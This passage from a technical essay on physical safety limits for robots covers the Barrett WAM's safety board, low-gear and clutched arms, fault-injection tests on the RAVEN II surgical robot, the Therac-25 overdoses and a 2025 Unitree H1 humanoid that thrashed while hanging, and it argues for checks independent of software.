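In the idle state, the drives ignore torque commands and connect each motor's windings together, like a moteus drive set to "brake". A turning motor acts as a generator, and here its voltage drives a current through its own windings. That current produces a torque against the motion. At the joint, this torque is

τ_brake = N²K_t²ω / R

where N is the gear ratio, K_t the motor's torque constant, ω the joint's speed and R the resistance of the windings. The torque is large when the joint moves fast and zero when it stands still. The arm therefore slows quickly, but its joints never lock. Barrett designed the braking this way so that the arm wouldn't trap a person it had pinned. The drawback is that a raised arm slowly sinks.

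Idle braking depends on working drives. According to the 2008 manual, a newly switched-on arm normally has no braking in the idle state until a control program starts.

If the arm is still above its speed limit half a second after going idle, the board triggers an emergency stop. It cuts the motor power and connects the supply line to ground, which brakes the joints even if the drives haven't responded. At more than 1 m/s, the arm travels over 50 cm in that half second, so this backup is slow for an arm that reaches about 0.9 m.

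An emergency stop is also more disruptive because the drives lose the motor angles, which they keep after an idle stop. Someone then has to close the program, move the arm to its home position by hand and start again. Barrett therefore uses the emergency stop for faults that suggest the drives themselves may be unreliable, such as a missing heartbeat, and the idle state for most others.

### Which faults the board survives

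The board keeps working if the control PC crashes. According to the reference page for Barrett's control library, it ignores software requests to leave the emergency stop or to go from idle to active, so a person has to press buttons on a handheld pendant. On the FR3, by contrast, a program can clear most errors.

The speed and torque limits have less protection, because a program can change them during a session over the same bus that carries the motor commands. The number format allows a speed limit of almost 8 m/s, at which the arm would have about 64 times the kinetic energy it has at 1 m/s. The limits return to their defaults at power-up, so a bad setting doesn't last into the next session.

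A program can also tell the board to ignore faults. This has a legitimate use during homing, when the PC writes new starting angles into the drives and the sudden change looks like a very high speed. The 2008 manual describes a counter, typically set from 0 to 20, that drops by one each time the board ignores a fault. If a program sets it to 20 and homing causes only one fault, the board will ignore the next 19, including real ones.

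The same manual warns users not to bypass the safety system by setting a drive's operating mode directly. This suggests a faulty program could make an idle drive accept torque commands again. The emergency stop would still work, because it cuts the power.

The speed check uses the same angle measurements as the controller, so one bad sensor can cause errors in both. It also relies on correct homing. If the arm is straight and points 30° away from vertical, but the stored angle is 10°, turning the base moves the arm 2.9 times as fast as the board calculates. The board is one of Barrett's drive units without a motor, and each unit has one processor, which suggests a single channel rather than the two usual in Category 3.

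The speed check ignores the wrist and the tool. If the wrist turns at 5 radians per second, the end of a 20 cm tool moves at 1 m/s relative to the arm. If the arm is also moving at almost 1 m/s in the same direction, the tool reaches nearly 2 m/s without triggering a stop.

### Full torque on the WAM

Each drive clips its torque to a stored maximum, which the 2008 manual sets at 4,860 units for the first three motors. The board's torque threshold is 7% higher, so a policy that commands the maximum doesn't trip it. At that maximum, joint 1 produces about 76 newton-metres through its gear ratio of 42. If the arm's inertia about that joint is 1 kg·m², as in the FR3 example, a point 0.9 m away takes about 15 milliseconds to reach 1 m/s, the speed at which the board stops the arm. The FR3's default checks allowed the hand to reach 1.8 m/s.

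The board gives much less protection if the arm is pressing on something. A torque of 76 newton-metres produces 84 newtons at 0.9 m from the joint and about 250 newtons at 0.3 m. Neither check stops the arm, because it isn't moving and the commanded torque is below the threshold. A lab could lower the torque threshold, but the board applies one value to every motor, and a value low enough to protect someone from the wrist might stop the shoulder from lifting the arm.

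### Torque ceilings and reflected inertia

Some limits come from the motor and gears and work without any program. Kulkarni, Schmitz and colleagues (2020), in *Development and evaluation of a linear series clutch actuator*, point out that passive mechanisms respond to outside forces with no time delay. With the current at its maximum, the torque formula for motor drives gives the most a joint can produce:

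τ_max = N K_t I_max

where I_max is the largest current that the motor and its drive can handle. The limit is mechanical only if nothing in software holds the current below that value. On the WAM, the 76 newton-metres at joint 1 come from a drive setting that keeps the steel cables at about a fifth of their breaking strength. The manual lists a peak torque for the motor that would give 265 newton-metres at the joint, if the drive can supply the current. The cables wouldn't act as a fuse either, since even that torque is below their rated breaking strength.

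Gears also multiply the rotor's inertia, as felt at the joint, by N², because the rotor turns N times as fast as the joint. If the rotor has inertia J and the joint turns at speed ω, the rotor's kinetic energy is

E = ½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

Take a rotor of 0.0001 kg·m² in a joint turning at 2 radians per second.

| Gear ratio | Reflected inertia | Rotor's energy at 2 rad/s | Mass felt 0.6 m from the joint |
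|---|---|---|---|
| 100:1 | 1 kg·m² | 2 J | 2.8 kg |
| 10:1 | 0.01 kg·m² | 0.02 J | 28 g |

The arm also carries energy, which is 0.72 joules at this speed for a 1 kg mass 0.6 m from the joint. The total is therefore 2.72 joules with the high gear ratio, less than four times the 0.74 joules with the low one.

A low ratio helps only if the transmission also has little friction. Barrett lists a total joint friction of 3 newton-metres for the WAM. Even if all of that friction were in one joint, a push of a little over 3 newtons, 0.9 m from the joint, would overcome it.

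### The Blue arm and the cost of low gearing

Gealy, McKinley and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Direct Drive for Low-Cost Compliant Robotic Manipulation*, built a seven-joint arm called Blue with low gear ratios. In each drive, a toothed belt connects a 16-tooth pulley on the motor to a 114-tooth pulley, giving a ratio of 7.125:1. The rotor's inertia of 0.0005 kg·m² is equivalent to 0.025 kg·m² at the joint, about 3% of the moving arm's maximum inertia of 0.75 kg·m². With a 100:1 gear, the same rotor would add 5 kg·m².

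Turning one belt stage by hand takes 0.89 newton-metres of torque, or about 2 newtons of force at 0.42 m, the arm's middle reach. The gripper closes with 60 newtons, but a person needs at most 24 newtons to force it open. A trapped finger is therefore easier to free than it would be from an arm whose joints lock.

Blue has no torque sensors and estimates torque from motor current, so friction still limits how well it can control force. In the worst case, friction in a two-motor joint leaves a torque uncertainty of 2.6 newton-metres, equivalent to about 6 newtons at 0.42 m from the joint.

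Blue can carry 2 kg continuously at middle reach, or 4 kg for 70% of the time. The main constraint is heat. A motor that contributes a torque τ at the joint produces heat at a rate of

P = (τ / (N K_m))²

where K_m, the motor constant, measures how much torque the motor produces for a given amount of heat. Blue's K_m is 0.33 newton-metres per square root of a watt. If two shoulder motors share a load of 20 newton-metres, they produce 36 watts of heat, close to the 40 watts that they can shed at 70 °C with a fan running. Behind gears with ten times the ratio, the same motors would produce 0.36 watts.

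Most of those 20 newton-metres go into holding up the arm itself. Gealy and colleagues calculate that Blue can carry only 0.5 kg continuously at full stretch. It can hold 2 kg in that position for about two minutes, then needs seven minutes of rest. A policy that holds a heavy object still at arm's length could therefore overheat the motors without making any dangerous movement.

Low gearing makes the arm easy to push, but the arm also needs more room to stop, because braking torque from the windings grows with the square of the gear ratio. One Blue motor with its windings connected would damp its joint with about 5.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian. An arm with an inertia of 0.75 kg·m² moving horizontally at 2 radians per second would coast another 0.27 radian, or 19 cm at a reach of 0.7 m.

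These drawbacks may be acceptable for learning research. Blue returned to within 3.7 mm of its starting point, and a camera-based policy can correct some position errors. Gealy and colleagues estimated that Blue could sell for under $5,000 in large production runs, compared with $135,000 for a WAM. The payload limits still rule out many jobs, and software can't overcome them.

### Clutches between the motor and the joint

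A clutch between the motor and the link lets an arm keep a high gear ratio in normal work. It slips when the torque exceeds a threshold, so an obstacle the arm hits doesn't have to stop the motor. Lauzier (2011) put a clutch at each joint of a four-joint arm in a French-language doctoral thesis, *Mécanismes de sécurité pour l'interaction physique humain-robot*. In each clutch, a small actuator pressed a stack of aluminium discs together, and pressing harder raised the threshold.

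Lauzier predicted that at 6.5 cm/s one of the clutches would slip at a contact force of 21.6 newtons, and it slipped slightly above that. At 1.17 m/s with a limit of 18 newtons, the force peaked at about 130 newtons before falling back to the limit, because the link beyond the clutch still had to stop after the clutch disconnected the motor. A clutch therefore limits a sustained push much better than a fast impact.

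The thresholds were also inaccurate. In one series of tests, the clutches slipped on average 2.1 newton-metres above the commanded values. Lauzier estimated that one clutch slipped at 9.6 newton-metres instead of 6.3, an error of more than 50%. Sideways loads on the clutches may explain part of the error.

Ostyn, Vanderborght and Crevecoeur, in *Series Clutched Actuation for Collision Tolerant High-Speed Robots*, found a similar limitation on a two-link arm, where clutches protect the robot far better than they protect a person. The clutches, which slipped at 240 newton-metres in the shoulder and 90 in the elbow, reduced the torque on the gears by about a factor of ten. But the elbow clutch reduced the measured collision force at the tool by only 8% compared with a rigid elbow, less than the 20% predicted by simulation.

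The clutch's design determines what the arm does after the clutch slips. Lauzier also tested a clutch that uses balls held in holes by a spring. Once the balls jump out, it transmits only a fraction of its threshold torque, so a raised arm may collapse. A friction clutch keeps transmitting roughly its threshold torque while it slips. The clutches used by Ostyn and colleagues combine both principles and still transmit enough torque after slipping to hold the arm up. The robot can then move slowly to a position where the clutch locks again.

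### Adjusting a mechanical limit to the task

A fixed clutch has the same threshold for delicate and heavy work. Ostyn and colleagues set their thresholds high enough for the arm to push an 8 kg box at 1 m/s without the clutches slipping. An arm with those thresholds could also push hard against a person. With the forearm level, 90 newton-metres at the elbow produces 240 newtons at the end of the 0.375 m forearm.

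Lauzier's adjustable clutches avoid this problem by changing their thresholds as the arm moves. The controller calculates how much torque each joint may transmit in the current pose without exceeding a chosen force at the hand. The clutches still restrict the force available for work. In a simulation with a maximum of 100 newtons, the force reliably available in the arm's weakest direction was less than 40 newtons, because four joint limits can't produce the same force limit in every direction.

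Making the clutch adjustable also makes it depend on software again, because a program sets the torque at which it slips, even though the slipping itself needs no program. A bug could set every threshold to 20 newton-metres, the highest value Lauzier's controller used. The emergency stop that followed a slip also ran in the controller. For use outside the lab, Lauzier recommends a separate logic controller between the computer and the motor amplifiers, so that someone reprogramming the robot can't disable the stop by accident.

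### A weak motor can still build up speed

A torque limit caps how hard a motor can push a joint, but the joint can keep accelerating. A motor that produces 5 newton-metres at a joint, moving a 1 kg mass horizontally 0.6 m from the axis, pushes the mass with about 8 newtons at a standstill. Without friction, the mass completes a quarter turn in just under half a second, by which point it is moving at 4 m/s and carries about 7.9 joules. Stopping it within 1 cm takes an average force of 785 newtons.

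The supply voltage limits a motor's speed. As the motor speeds up, it generates a voltage that opposes the supply, and it stops accelerating when the two are nearly equal. Blue's motors turn at 6.8 revolutions per minute per volt, so a 48-volt supply gives about 4.8 radians per second at the joint, or 3.4 m/s at a reach of 0.7 m. A higher gear ratio lowers the maximum speed and raises the maximum force. With ten times the ratio, the same motor would move the joint at only a tenth of that speed but could push ten times as hard.

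Gravity can accelerate an arm past this speed, and even 3.4 m/s is too fast near people, so a low-ratio arm still needs a speed limit in its electronics. At a limit of 1 m/s, the 1 kg mass would carry half a joule of kinetic energy, and stopping it within 1 cm would take an average force of 50 newtons.

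## RAVEN II and Therac-25: what happened when only software held the limit

RAVEN II is an open research robot for surgery. A surgeon steers its two cable-driven arms from a separate console. Eighteen research institutes have adopted RAVEN robots, according to *Raven* (Li, Hannaford and Rosen, 2019). RAVEN II has a separate device that can apply the brakes, but the check on motor current runs in the same program that calculates the currents. The WAM's safety board, by contrast, reads the torque commands after they leave the control PC.

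In 2015, researchers put faults into RAVEN II's software to find out which ones its safety mechanisms would stop. Some faults made the arms jump hard enough to break their cables. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, also relied on software for checks that hardware had made on earlier machines, and it gave six patients massive overdoses.

### How RAVEN II stops itself

*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes RAVEN II's control system. The console sends the desired position of the instruments and the state of a foot pedal over a network. A program on a Linux computer turns these into motor currents 1,000 times a second and sends them through USB interface boards to the motor controllers. The same program exchanges signals with a logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates the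 brakes.

A person starts the robot by pressing a physical button. During homing, the arms move from their resting position into the surgical field. After that, the brakes hold them still until the surgeon presses the foot pedal.

The program's overdriveDetect function compares the commanded currents with a safe limit. The program sends a square wave to the logic controller until a current exceeds that limit. When the wave stops, a watchdog in the logic controller times out and puts the robot into an emergency stop, with the brakes on.

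Like other watchdogs, this one handles a crash, a power cut or a disconnected cable well. But the wave shows only that the program is running and that the program's own check has found no excessive current. The logic controller receives no measurement from the motors that it could use to verify this.

### Fault injection

A robot's safety limits have no visible effect during normal operation, so it can run for years without anyone learning whether they work. Fault injection tests them by causing faults on purpose. In software fault injection, a tool changes values or code inside the running program to imitate a bug, a bad sensor or a failing circuit.

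Alemzadeh and colleagues defined each fault by a location in the code, a trigger and a variable to change. For example, their tool could set the speed to zero on every 100th cycle in the function that estimates motor speed. Most random changes to a large program reveal little, so the team first analysed which commands would be dangerous in which conditions. One dangerous case is when the program sends a motor command while the logic controller is in a different state. They then looked for places in the code where a fault could cause this.

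The first version of the test tool injected faults by pausing the program, changing a variable and letting the program continue. In the control loop, even these short pauses made the program miss its one-millisecond deadline, and the instruments shook and moved without a command. The team had to compile the faults into that part of the program instead. A small delay in the control loop can therefore move the arm even when every value in the program is correct.

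The team replayed a recorded surgical movement as the surgeon's input. A relay replaced the start button so that the tests could run without a person.

### What the current check caught

The study simulated 45 scenarios, with faults at 25 locations in 13 functions, and ran 2,146 experiments on the real robot. In most runs the fault had no visible effect, or the robot stopped or crashed before the team's system finished logging. The team also chose faults for their potential to cause harm rather than for how often they occur, so the counts don't give a failure rate.

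In 23 scenarios, the fault corrupted the console inputs or the control algorithm. The paper divides the results as follows but does not account for one scenario.

| Result | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| overdriveDetect found the fault and forced an emergency stop | 9 |
| Unintended movement, collision or cable damage | 6 |
| Robot hung in a stationary state without potential harm | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

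The current check detected the problem and stopped the robot when the team corrupted the measured motor positions, but corrupted motor speeds were harder to catch. In one case, the estimated speed dropped to zero every so often during homing, and an instrument overshot its home position and hit the floor of the surgical field.

A plausible explanation is that the two errors affect the current differently. Under the spring-and-damper law, a large position error produces a large torque, which needs a large current. A speed reading of zero removes the damping, so the arm can overshoot without drawing enough current to trip the limit. Some out-of-range console inputs also made the instruments jump slightly without triggering a stop.

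The faults' effects also depended on the phase of operation. The speed faults had an effect only during homing, so testing only normal operation would have missed the collision. The console faults had an effect only after homing.

### Wrong currents after the check

The clearest failure came from a separate group of scenarios involving USB communication faults. The team replaced the current commands with a constant random value in the function that sends packets to the motor controllers. Nothing happened during homing, but afterwards the arms jumped abruptly and cables broke.

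In the likely sequence, the program first calculates normal currents, and overdriveDetect finds them within the limit, so the square wave continues. The packet function then replaces the already checked currents with the wrong value, and the motor controllers apply it. The logic controller leaves the brakes off because it is still receiving the square wave and the pedal signal.

The paper doesn't report the state of the wave at the moment of the jump. It does record that the software went into an emergency stop in these runs, but the stop didn't prevent damage to the cables. The software may have stopped because the arms were suddenly far from their targets, so the program calculated large correcting currents and its own check rejected them.

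A stop that begins after the arm has moved may be too late. Suppose a wrong motor current accelerates a joint at 100 radians per second squared, and the brakes take 50 milliseconds to grip. By then the joint is turning at 5 radians per second, and an instrument tip 0.3 m from the joint has moved nearly 4 cm.

In a related test, the team fixed the current commands at −1,000 in the TorqueToDAC function. Both arms jumped, and cables broke on both. The team ran this test only once because it risked damaging the robot. Each broken cable put the robot out of use for almost an hour.

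Moving the check to the last line of the program would protect against bugs in the code before it, but not against the converter on the interface board failing and sending the wrong current to the motor, one of the hardware faults these tests imitated. A check in the motor controllers, like the current limits in the drives of low-cost arms, could catch both kinds of fault. As with any current limit, the robot would also need an independent limit on speed or position.

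### The motor feedback that was missing

Alemzadeh and colleagues found four gaps in RAVEN II's protection. No hardware detected unsafe motor commands, and the logic controller received no feedback from the motor controllers or brakes. Nothing monitored the homing process or the communication through the USB boards.

The robot's original specification required the logic controller to monitor the hardware, using feedback from the motors and brakes, but the team found that the robot they tested lacked this monitoring. Someone who read only the specification would have believed the robot had an independent check.

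Li and colleagues, who include two of the robot's developers, wrote in 2019 that the logic controller guarantees reliable detection of software failures. That is reasonable for a program that stops or finds its own fault, but in the 2015 tests detection was not reliable when the program kept running while the motors received wrong currents. Their overview doesn't mention any motor feedback to the logic controller.

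More monitoring would also create more ways to stop the robot needlessly, and RAVEN II already had several. In 17 scenarios, faults in the USB link or in communication with the logic controller left the robot unresponsive or unable to start. In one of these, a corrupted packet falsely indicated that the logic controller was in an emergency stop, so the program ended the square wave, which caused a real emergency stop.

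Stopping a surgical robot in the middle of an operation can harm the patient. Alemzadeh and colleagues examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. In 488 of 536 cases where the robot detected a system error during a procedure, the surgical team had to restart the system, postpone the operation or, in about 300 cases, switch to another surgical method. In one case, surgeons lost control of the robot's arms three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas and had to switch to open surgery. An independent limit for a surgical robot therefore needs a threshold that ordinary work rarely reaches, and surgeons need a way to remove the instruments after a stop.

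### Fault injection in simulators

Tests that break cables are expensive, so most robot testing research uses simulators. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing. Of the 59 that dealt mainly with the test environment, 43 covered simulation and 13 covered real-world tests. Fault injection for RAVEN II has also moved to simulation. *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2020) connected the robot's control software to a simulated robot and injected faults in that setup.

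Newer tools can test learned policies by injecting faults. *Failing Gracefully* (2026) describes one that simulates faults in a robot's actuators, sensors and gripper, including gradual ones such as a joint whose friction increases with wear. In *EAST* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues injected faults into six simulated manipulation tasks run by two kinds of policy. The faults included releasing an object before the receiver was ready and delaying the commands to one arm.

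In 82 runs, the policy completed its task but the robot violated a safety rule along the way. A lab that measures only the success rate would count all of these as good runs. The tool also checks whether each fault took effect, which it could confirm for 63 of the 74 combinations of task, policy and fault type. Without that check, a fault that never reached the robot could be mistaken for one the robot handled safely.

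A simulator contains only the connections its builders modelled. In a simulator built from RAVEN II's original specification, the logic controller would have received motor feedback and could have stopped the arm, but the real robot had no such feedback. Simulation is useful for trying thousands of faults, but engineers still have to test the safety mechanism on the actual machine, perhaps with reduced motor power or the cables disconnected.

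### Therac-25 and its turntable

Two decades before co-authoring the RAVEN II study, Nancy Leveson investigated accidents involving the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner (1993) explain in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* that both treatments began with an electron beam, but X-rays needed a beam current about 100 times higher. A turntable moved different equipment into the beam for each treatment. For X-rays, this included a target that turned the electrons into X-rays and a metal filter that absorbed much of the output. If the high current came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive an enormous dose.

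Earlier machines had mechanical and electrical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), replaced many of them with software checks on the Therac-25. The machine still had an interlock system that cut the power after some hardware malfunctions, but the software both positioned the turntable and checked its position.

Six massive overdoses followed between June 1985 and January 1987. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then changed it to "e" for electron. The software was setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it missed changes made during most of that time. One part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the beam settings for X-rays, and the program didn't check whether the two matched.

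The patient should have received 180 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, on an area about a centimetre across. The beam had overwhelmed the radiation detectors, so the display showed far less than the prescribed dose. The operator, used to harmless interruptions, pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later. A second patient at the same clinic received an overdose in the same way in April and died within three weeks.

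The second known bug could disable a check. During setup, the software added one to a counter on each pass through a routine. Any value except zero made another routine check the turntable. The counter could hold numbers only up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. In January 1987, an operator in Yakima, Washington, pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aligning the patient. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

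### The same bug on the Therac-20

The bug behind the Tyler overdoses was also in the older Therac-20, because AECL had reused some of that machine's software in the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made unusual corrections on the console, and after the Tyler accidents Borger traced the blown fuses and tripped breakers to the same bug.

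On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored the beam and prevented it from turning on. The bug blew some fuses and wasted some of the university's time, but it exposed no patient to radiation. Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 is about as close to a controlled comparison as accident reports allow, although the two machines differed in other ways.

The interlocks also hid the bug. Users saw the machine stop now and then, but nobody connected the stops with a software error until people had died on another model. A robot lab can record every time a lower-level limit stops the arm and find out why. Otherwise, someone may later move the same policy or control code, with an undiagnosed fault, to an arm without that limit.

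Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, concludes that nobody can judge whether software is safe without considering the machine it controls. She also writes that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software, or let software control the backups that remain. RAVEN II does the second. Its brakes are hardware, but they engage in response to excessive current only if the software detects it.

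### A shutdown circuit outside the software

The Therac-25 shut itself off during the Tyler overdoses, but too late. The software required three consecutive high readings from the radiation detectors, which took about 300 milliseconds. AECL changed the software to react to a single high reading and added a separate circuit that works without the software. If one beam pulse exceeds a fixed threshold, the circuit blocks the trigger for further pulses. Only administrative staff can reset it.

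The circuit can't prevent the first pulse, and it uses the same radiation detectors as the software, so a faulty detector could affect both. AECL therefore added an independent sensor for the turntable's position and a hardware interlock to keep the beam from starting when the position was wrong. On a robot, the equivalent would be one device that stops the arm when it moves too fast and another that prevents it from starting in an unsafe position.

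AECL's 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong beam energy at 10⁻¹¹, without justification, and apparently left out software errors. A later AECL analysis assumed 10⁻⁴ software failures per hour, or one in about 14 months of continuous operation. If all those failures were dangerous, the rate would be just too high for PL a, the lowest performance level in ISO 13849-1. An outside consultant inspected the code but couldn't establish high confidence in the parts that controlled beam scanning and energy, so AECL fitted interlocks that worked without the computer.

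### Why fixing the bug wasn't enough

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch on the turntable, although it couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the switch system and claimed the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. After the overdoses in Tyler, AECL told clinics to remove the cap from the key that operators used to edit prescriptions and to tape over the key's contacts. Neither measure addressed the counter that later failed in Yakima.

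Leveson and Turner warn against this approach, writing, "There is always another software bug." They recommend designing the whole system so that no single software error can cause a catastrophe. They also caution against treating software as the only cause, since engineers would then have to either write perfect programs or use none. Other causes they identify are poor follow-up of incident reports, weak software engineering and unrealistic risk estimates.

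An independent check might have prevented at least some of the later overdoses. In September 1985, a consultant for the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable. Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for one that November, but AECL didn't install it at the time. After the Tyler accidents, AECL planned hardware and software changes, but it still hadn't installed them nine months later, when the 1987 overdose in Yakima happened. The company's quality assurance manager later said that those changes would have prevented the Yakima overdose.

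## Unitree H1 in 2025: a humanoid that thrashed while hanging from a stand

In July 2025, a Unitree H1, a Chinese-made humanoid, thrashed while hanging from a stand at the robot-combat company REK. This may have happened because a hip torque that holds the robot upright on the floor can fling its leg through the air when its feet are off the ground. Similarly, on the Therac-25, a beam current that was correct for one turntable position could kill a patient in another.

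### The July video and the May video

REK's Cix Liv posted a video in which the robot, hanging from a crane with people close by, suddenly begins to thrash. Ngo (2025) reports in *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* that the whole apparatus then crashed to the ground, narrowly missing the technicians. Knutsson (2025) writes in *Viral rogue robot sparks new AI safety fears* that the robot knocked over equipment and nearly brought down the crane. Knutsson's article is less consistent, since one caption identifies the robot as a different Unitree model, the G1. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* also reports that the crane collapsed, but its summary is AI-generated and adds little independent evidence. None of the three sources reports an injury.

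Liv asked viewers to share the video to help pay for repairs, and later gave a cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground." A full-body policy controls the legs, arms and torso together. This explanation is the operator's own account, and nobody had independently verified the clip when Ngo wrote about it. Some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. Unitree didn't answer Knutsson's questions before the article's deadline.

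The reports don't mention which policy REK ran, which torque, speed or position limits were active, or what ended the movement, so it's unclear from them whether any limit failed.

A similar video from May 2025 shows another H1 hanging from a frame in a Chinese factory. *Malfunction*, an article on the German technology news site heise, describes the robot flailing its arms as two engineers dodged the blows. One of them repositioned the suspension device, which had slipped, and switched the robot off. No one was hurt. heise suggests that a coding error was probably to blame, but this is a guess. Liv's explanation applies only to the July robot.

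### How a balancing policy could fail in the air

*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026) points out that common methods for teaching humanoids to copy human movements assume flat ground. A policy trained this way learns to control the robot with a floor under its feet. When the torso tilts, the robot pushes a leg against the floor, and the floor pushes back and straightens the torso.

A hanging robot has nothing to push against. If the harness tilts the torso, the policy moves a leg to correct it, but the leg swings freely and the tilt remains, so the policy commands another correction. Each swing also moves the torso, creating new errors to correct. Liv's explanation fits this pattern, though only a log of the robot's commands and joint movements could confirm it.

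### A dangerous kick within the joint limits

The H1 weighs 47 kg, according to Ngo. Suppose 30 kg of that is above the hips. If the robot stands on one leg and leans so that this mass is 0.2 m in front of the hip joint, the hip needs a torque of

30 × 9.81 × 0.2 = 59 newton-metres

to hold the body up. This is only about a sixth of the 360 newton-metres that New Atlas gives as the peak torque of the H1's joint motors.

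Now suppose the robot is hanging and the policy applies the same torque to a free leg. If the leg behaves like a 5 kg mass 0.4 m from the hip, its inertia is 0.8 kg·m², and it accelerates at about 74 rad/s². After a tenth of a second, the leg is turning at 7.4 rad/s, and a foot 0.8 m from the hip is moving at 5.9 m/s.

A torque limit below 59 newton-metres would weaken this kick, but the robot could no longer hold itself up in the leaning pose. A tighter speed limit could stop the robot from catching itself after a stumble, which might require swinging a leg 0.8 radian in 0.2 seconds. If the leg starts and ends at rest, its speed has to peak at about 8 radians per second, which is faster than the dangerous kick.

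Moving these limits from the policy's program into the motor drives would keep them working if that program crashed. But the drives would still allow the kick, because each joint is doing something that normal walking requires. Even the filter that earlier kept an H1 within its torque limits checks only the joints and whether the robot hits itself.

The stand can also fail even when every joint stays within its limits. A robot that moves its legs in time with its swinging can swing higher and higher, like a child on a swing. At the top of a 30° swing, a 47 kg robot pulls sideways on the hook with about 200 newtons, which is enough to tip a 40 kg stand if the hook is 2 m up and the stand's feet reach 0.5 m from its centre.

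### Detecting that the robot is hanging

The missing check is whether the floor is carrying the robot's weight. An accelerometer in the torso can't detect this alone, because it measures the force supporting the robot, which is the same whether it comes from the floor or a strap. Force sensors in the feet can't distinguish hanging from jumping, but combining the two kinds of sensor makes it possible to tell standing, hanging and jumping apart.

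| Situation | Total force on the feet | Accelerometer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | About 460 N | 9.8 m/s² |
| Hanging still | 0 | 9.8 m/s² |
| In the middle of a jump | 0 | Close to 0 |

These readings are least noisy before the policy starts, because thrashing disturbs the accelerometer. A lab could require the feet to carry at least 80% of the robot's weight, or about 370 newtons, for half a second before a walking policy starts. This would also prevent a start when the operator has lowered the robot to the floor but left half its weight on the strap.

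Without foot sensors, the robot could estimate the load on its legs from its motor currents. If a bent knee supports half the robot's weight along a line 0.1 m from the joint, it has to produce about 23 newton-metres of torque. But a straight knee needs almost no torque whether the robot is standing or hanging, so the estimate works only with the knees bent.

Checking during movement is harder. The H1 can do a standing backflip, and a jump 0.3 m high keeps both feet off the floor for about half a second. A timeout long enough to allow that jump would also let a hanging robot thrash for about half a second, when a tenth of a second was enough in the example. A walking policy could have a much shorter timeout, but the timeout would then have to depend on which policy is running.

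### Where the check could run

A policy wrapper has that information, so it can block a walking policy on a hanging robot while still allowing a program that tests one ankle. It is also the easiest place to add the check, which needs only a few lines of code if the sensors are already there. A script that bypasses the wrapper would also bypass the check.

The real-time controller can repeat the check every millisecond and reduce joint stiffness when the feet lose contact unexpectedly. It receives data from every joint, so it can estimate the load on both legs. But if it runs on the same computer as the policy, one failure can disable both the controller and the policy.

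A single motor drive can't make this decision. The drive at the knee often measures a low load during normal walking, because each foot leaves the floor in turn. It needs data from outside the joint to detect whether the other leg is carrying the robot.

A separate safety controller could collect that data and set limits for the drives to enforce. For example, a switch on the hoist's hook could detect a hanging load, and the safety controller could then set every leg motor's torque limit to 10 newton-metres. The leg in the example would accelerate at only 12.5 radians per second squared, and the motor couldn't hold it more than about 30° from vertical. This limit is independent of the policy only if the switch is wired to the safety controller and the policy's program can't change the limit.

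If the switch instead wrongly indicates that a standing robot is hanging, a 10 newton-metre limit will make the robot collapse. The safety controller should therefore change the limit only when the robot is sitting or hanging still. If the foot sensors fail while the robot is walking, the controller should begin a controlled stop and keep full torque available for balance.

Wheeled machines have an easier fallback. A driverless forklift stays upright when it stops, so it can always return to stricter limits. NVIDIA, the chip company, describes a system that uses cameras around a warehouse to relax a forklift's limits. When the forklift is inside a trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the system switches off its onboard safety functions, which would otherwise keep stopping it near the walls. If a person enters or a camera's view deteriorates, the system switches them back on. The decision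 runs on a part of the chip isolated from the main AI processors.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Cutting the power is a good response when a strap is holding the robot and the stand is stable. If the robot is standing unsupported, cutting the power makes it fall. If a rigid pole as tall as the H1, about 1.8 m, topples from upright, its top hits the ground at about 7.3 m/s. An unpowered humanoid also folds at the knees and hips, so the direction of its fall is harder to predict.

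Locking the joints would stop the limbs from thrashing, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-stride can topple. Damping makes a humanoid's legs fold more slowly, just as it slows a sinking arm, but it doesn't keep the robot's centre of mass above its feet, so the robot may still tip over. A leg that collapses slowly can still trap someone.

Kneeling or sitting down lowers the robot before the power goes off. This category 1 stop needs working motors, sensors and balancing software for perhaps a second or two, while standing still under power (category 2) needs them throughout. Neither helps much if the robot is stopping because its balancing software failed. A separate, simpler program for sitting down would then help, as would the learned stopping policy described earlier, as long as it can run when the main policy fails.

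If a knee motor has failed, even a good program may be unable to lower the robot safely. The remaining options are to damp the working joints or cut the power, and in either case to keep people far enough away. A robot 1.8 m tall can reach at least 1.8 m from its feet when it falls, and farther if its arms are outstretched or it drops something.

### How Agility's safety functions moved onto the robot

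The US company Agility, formerly Agility Robotics, builds Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. Its *Built for the Real World* describes how Digit's safety functions changed. By the third generation, Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot and separate from its software, but Digit fell if it lost communication with that controller.

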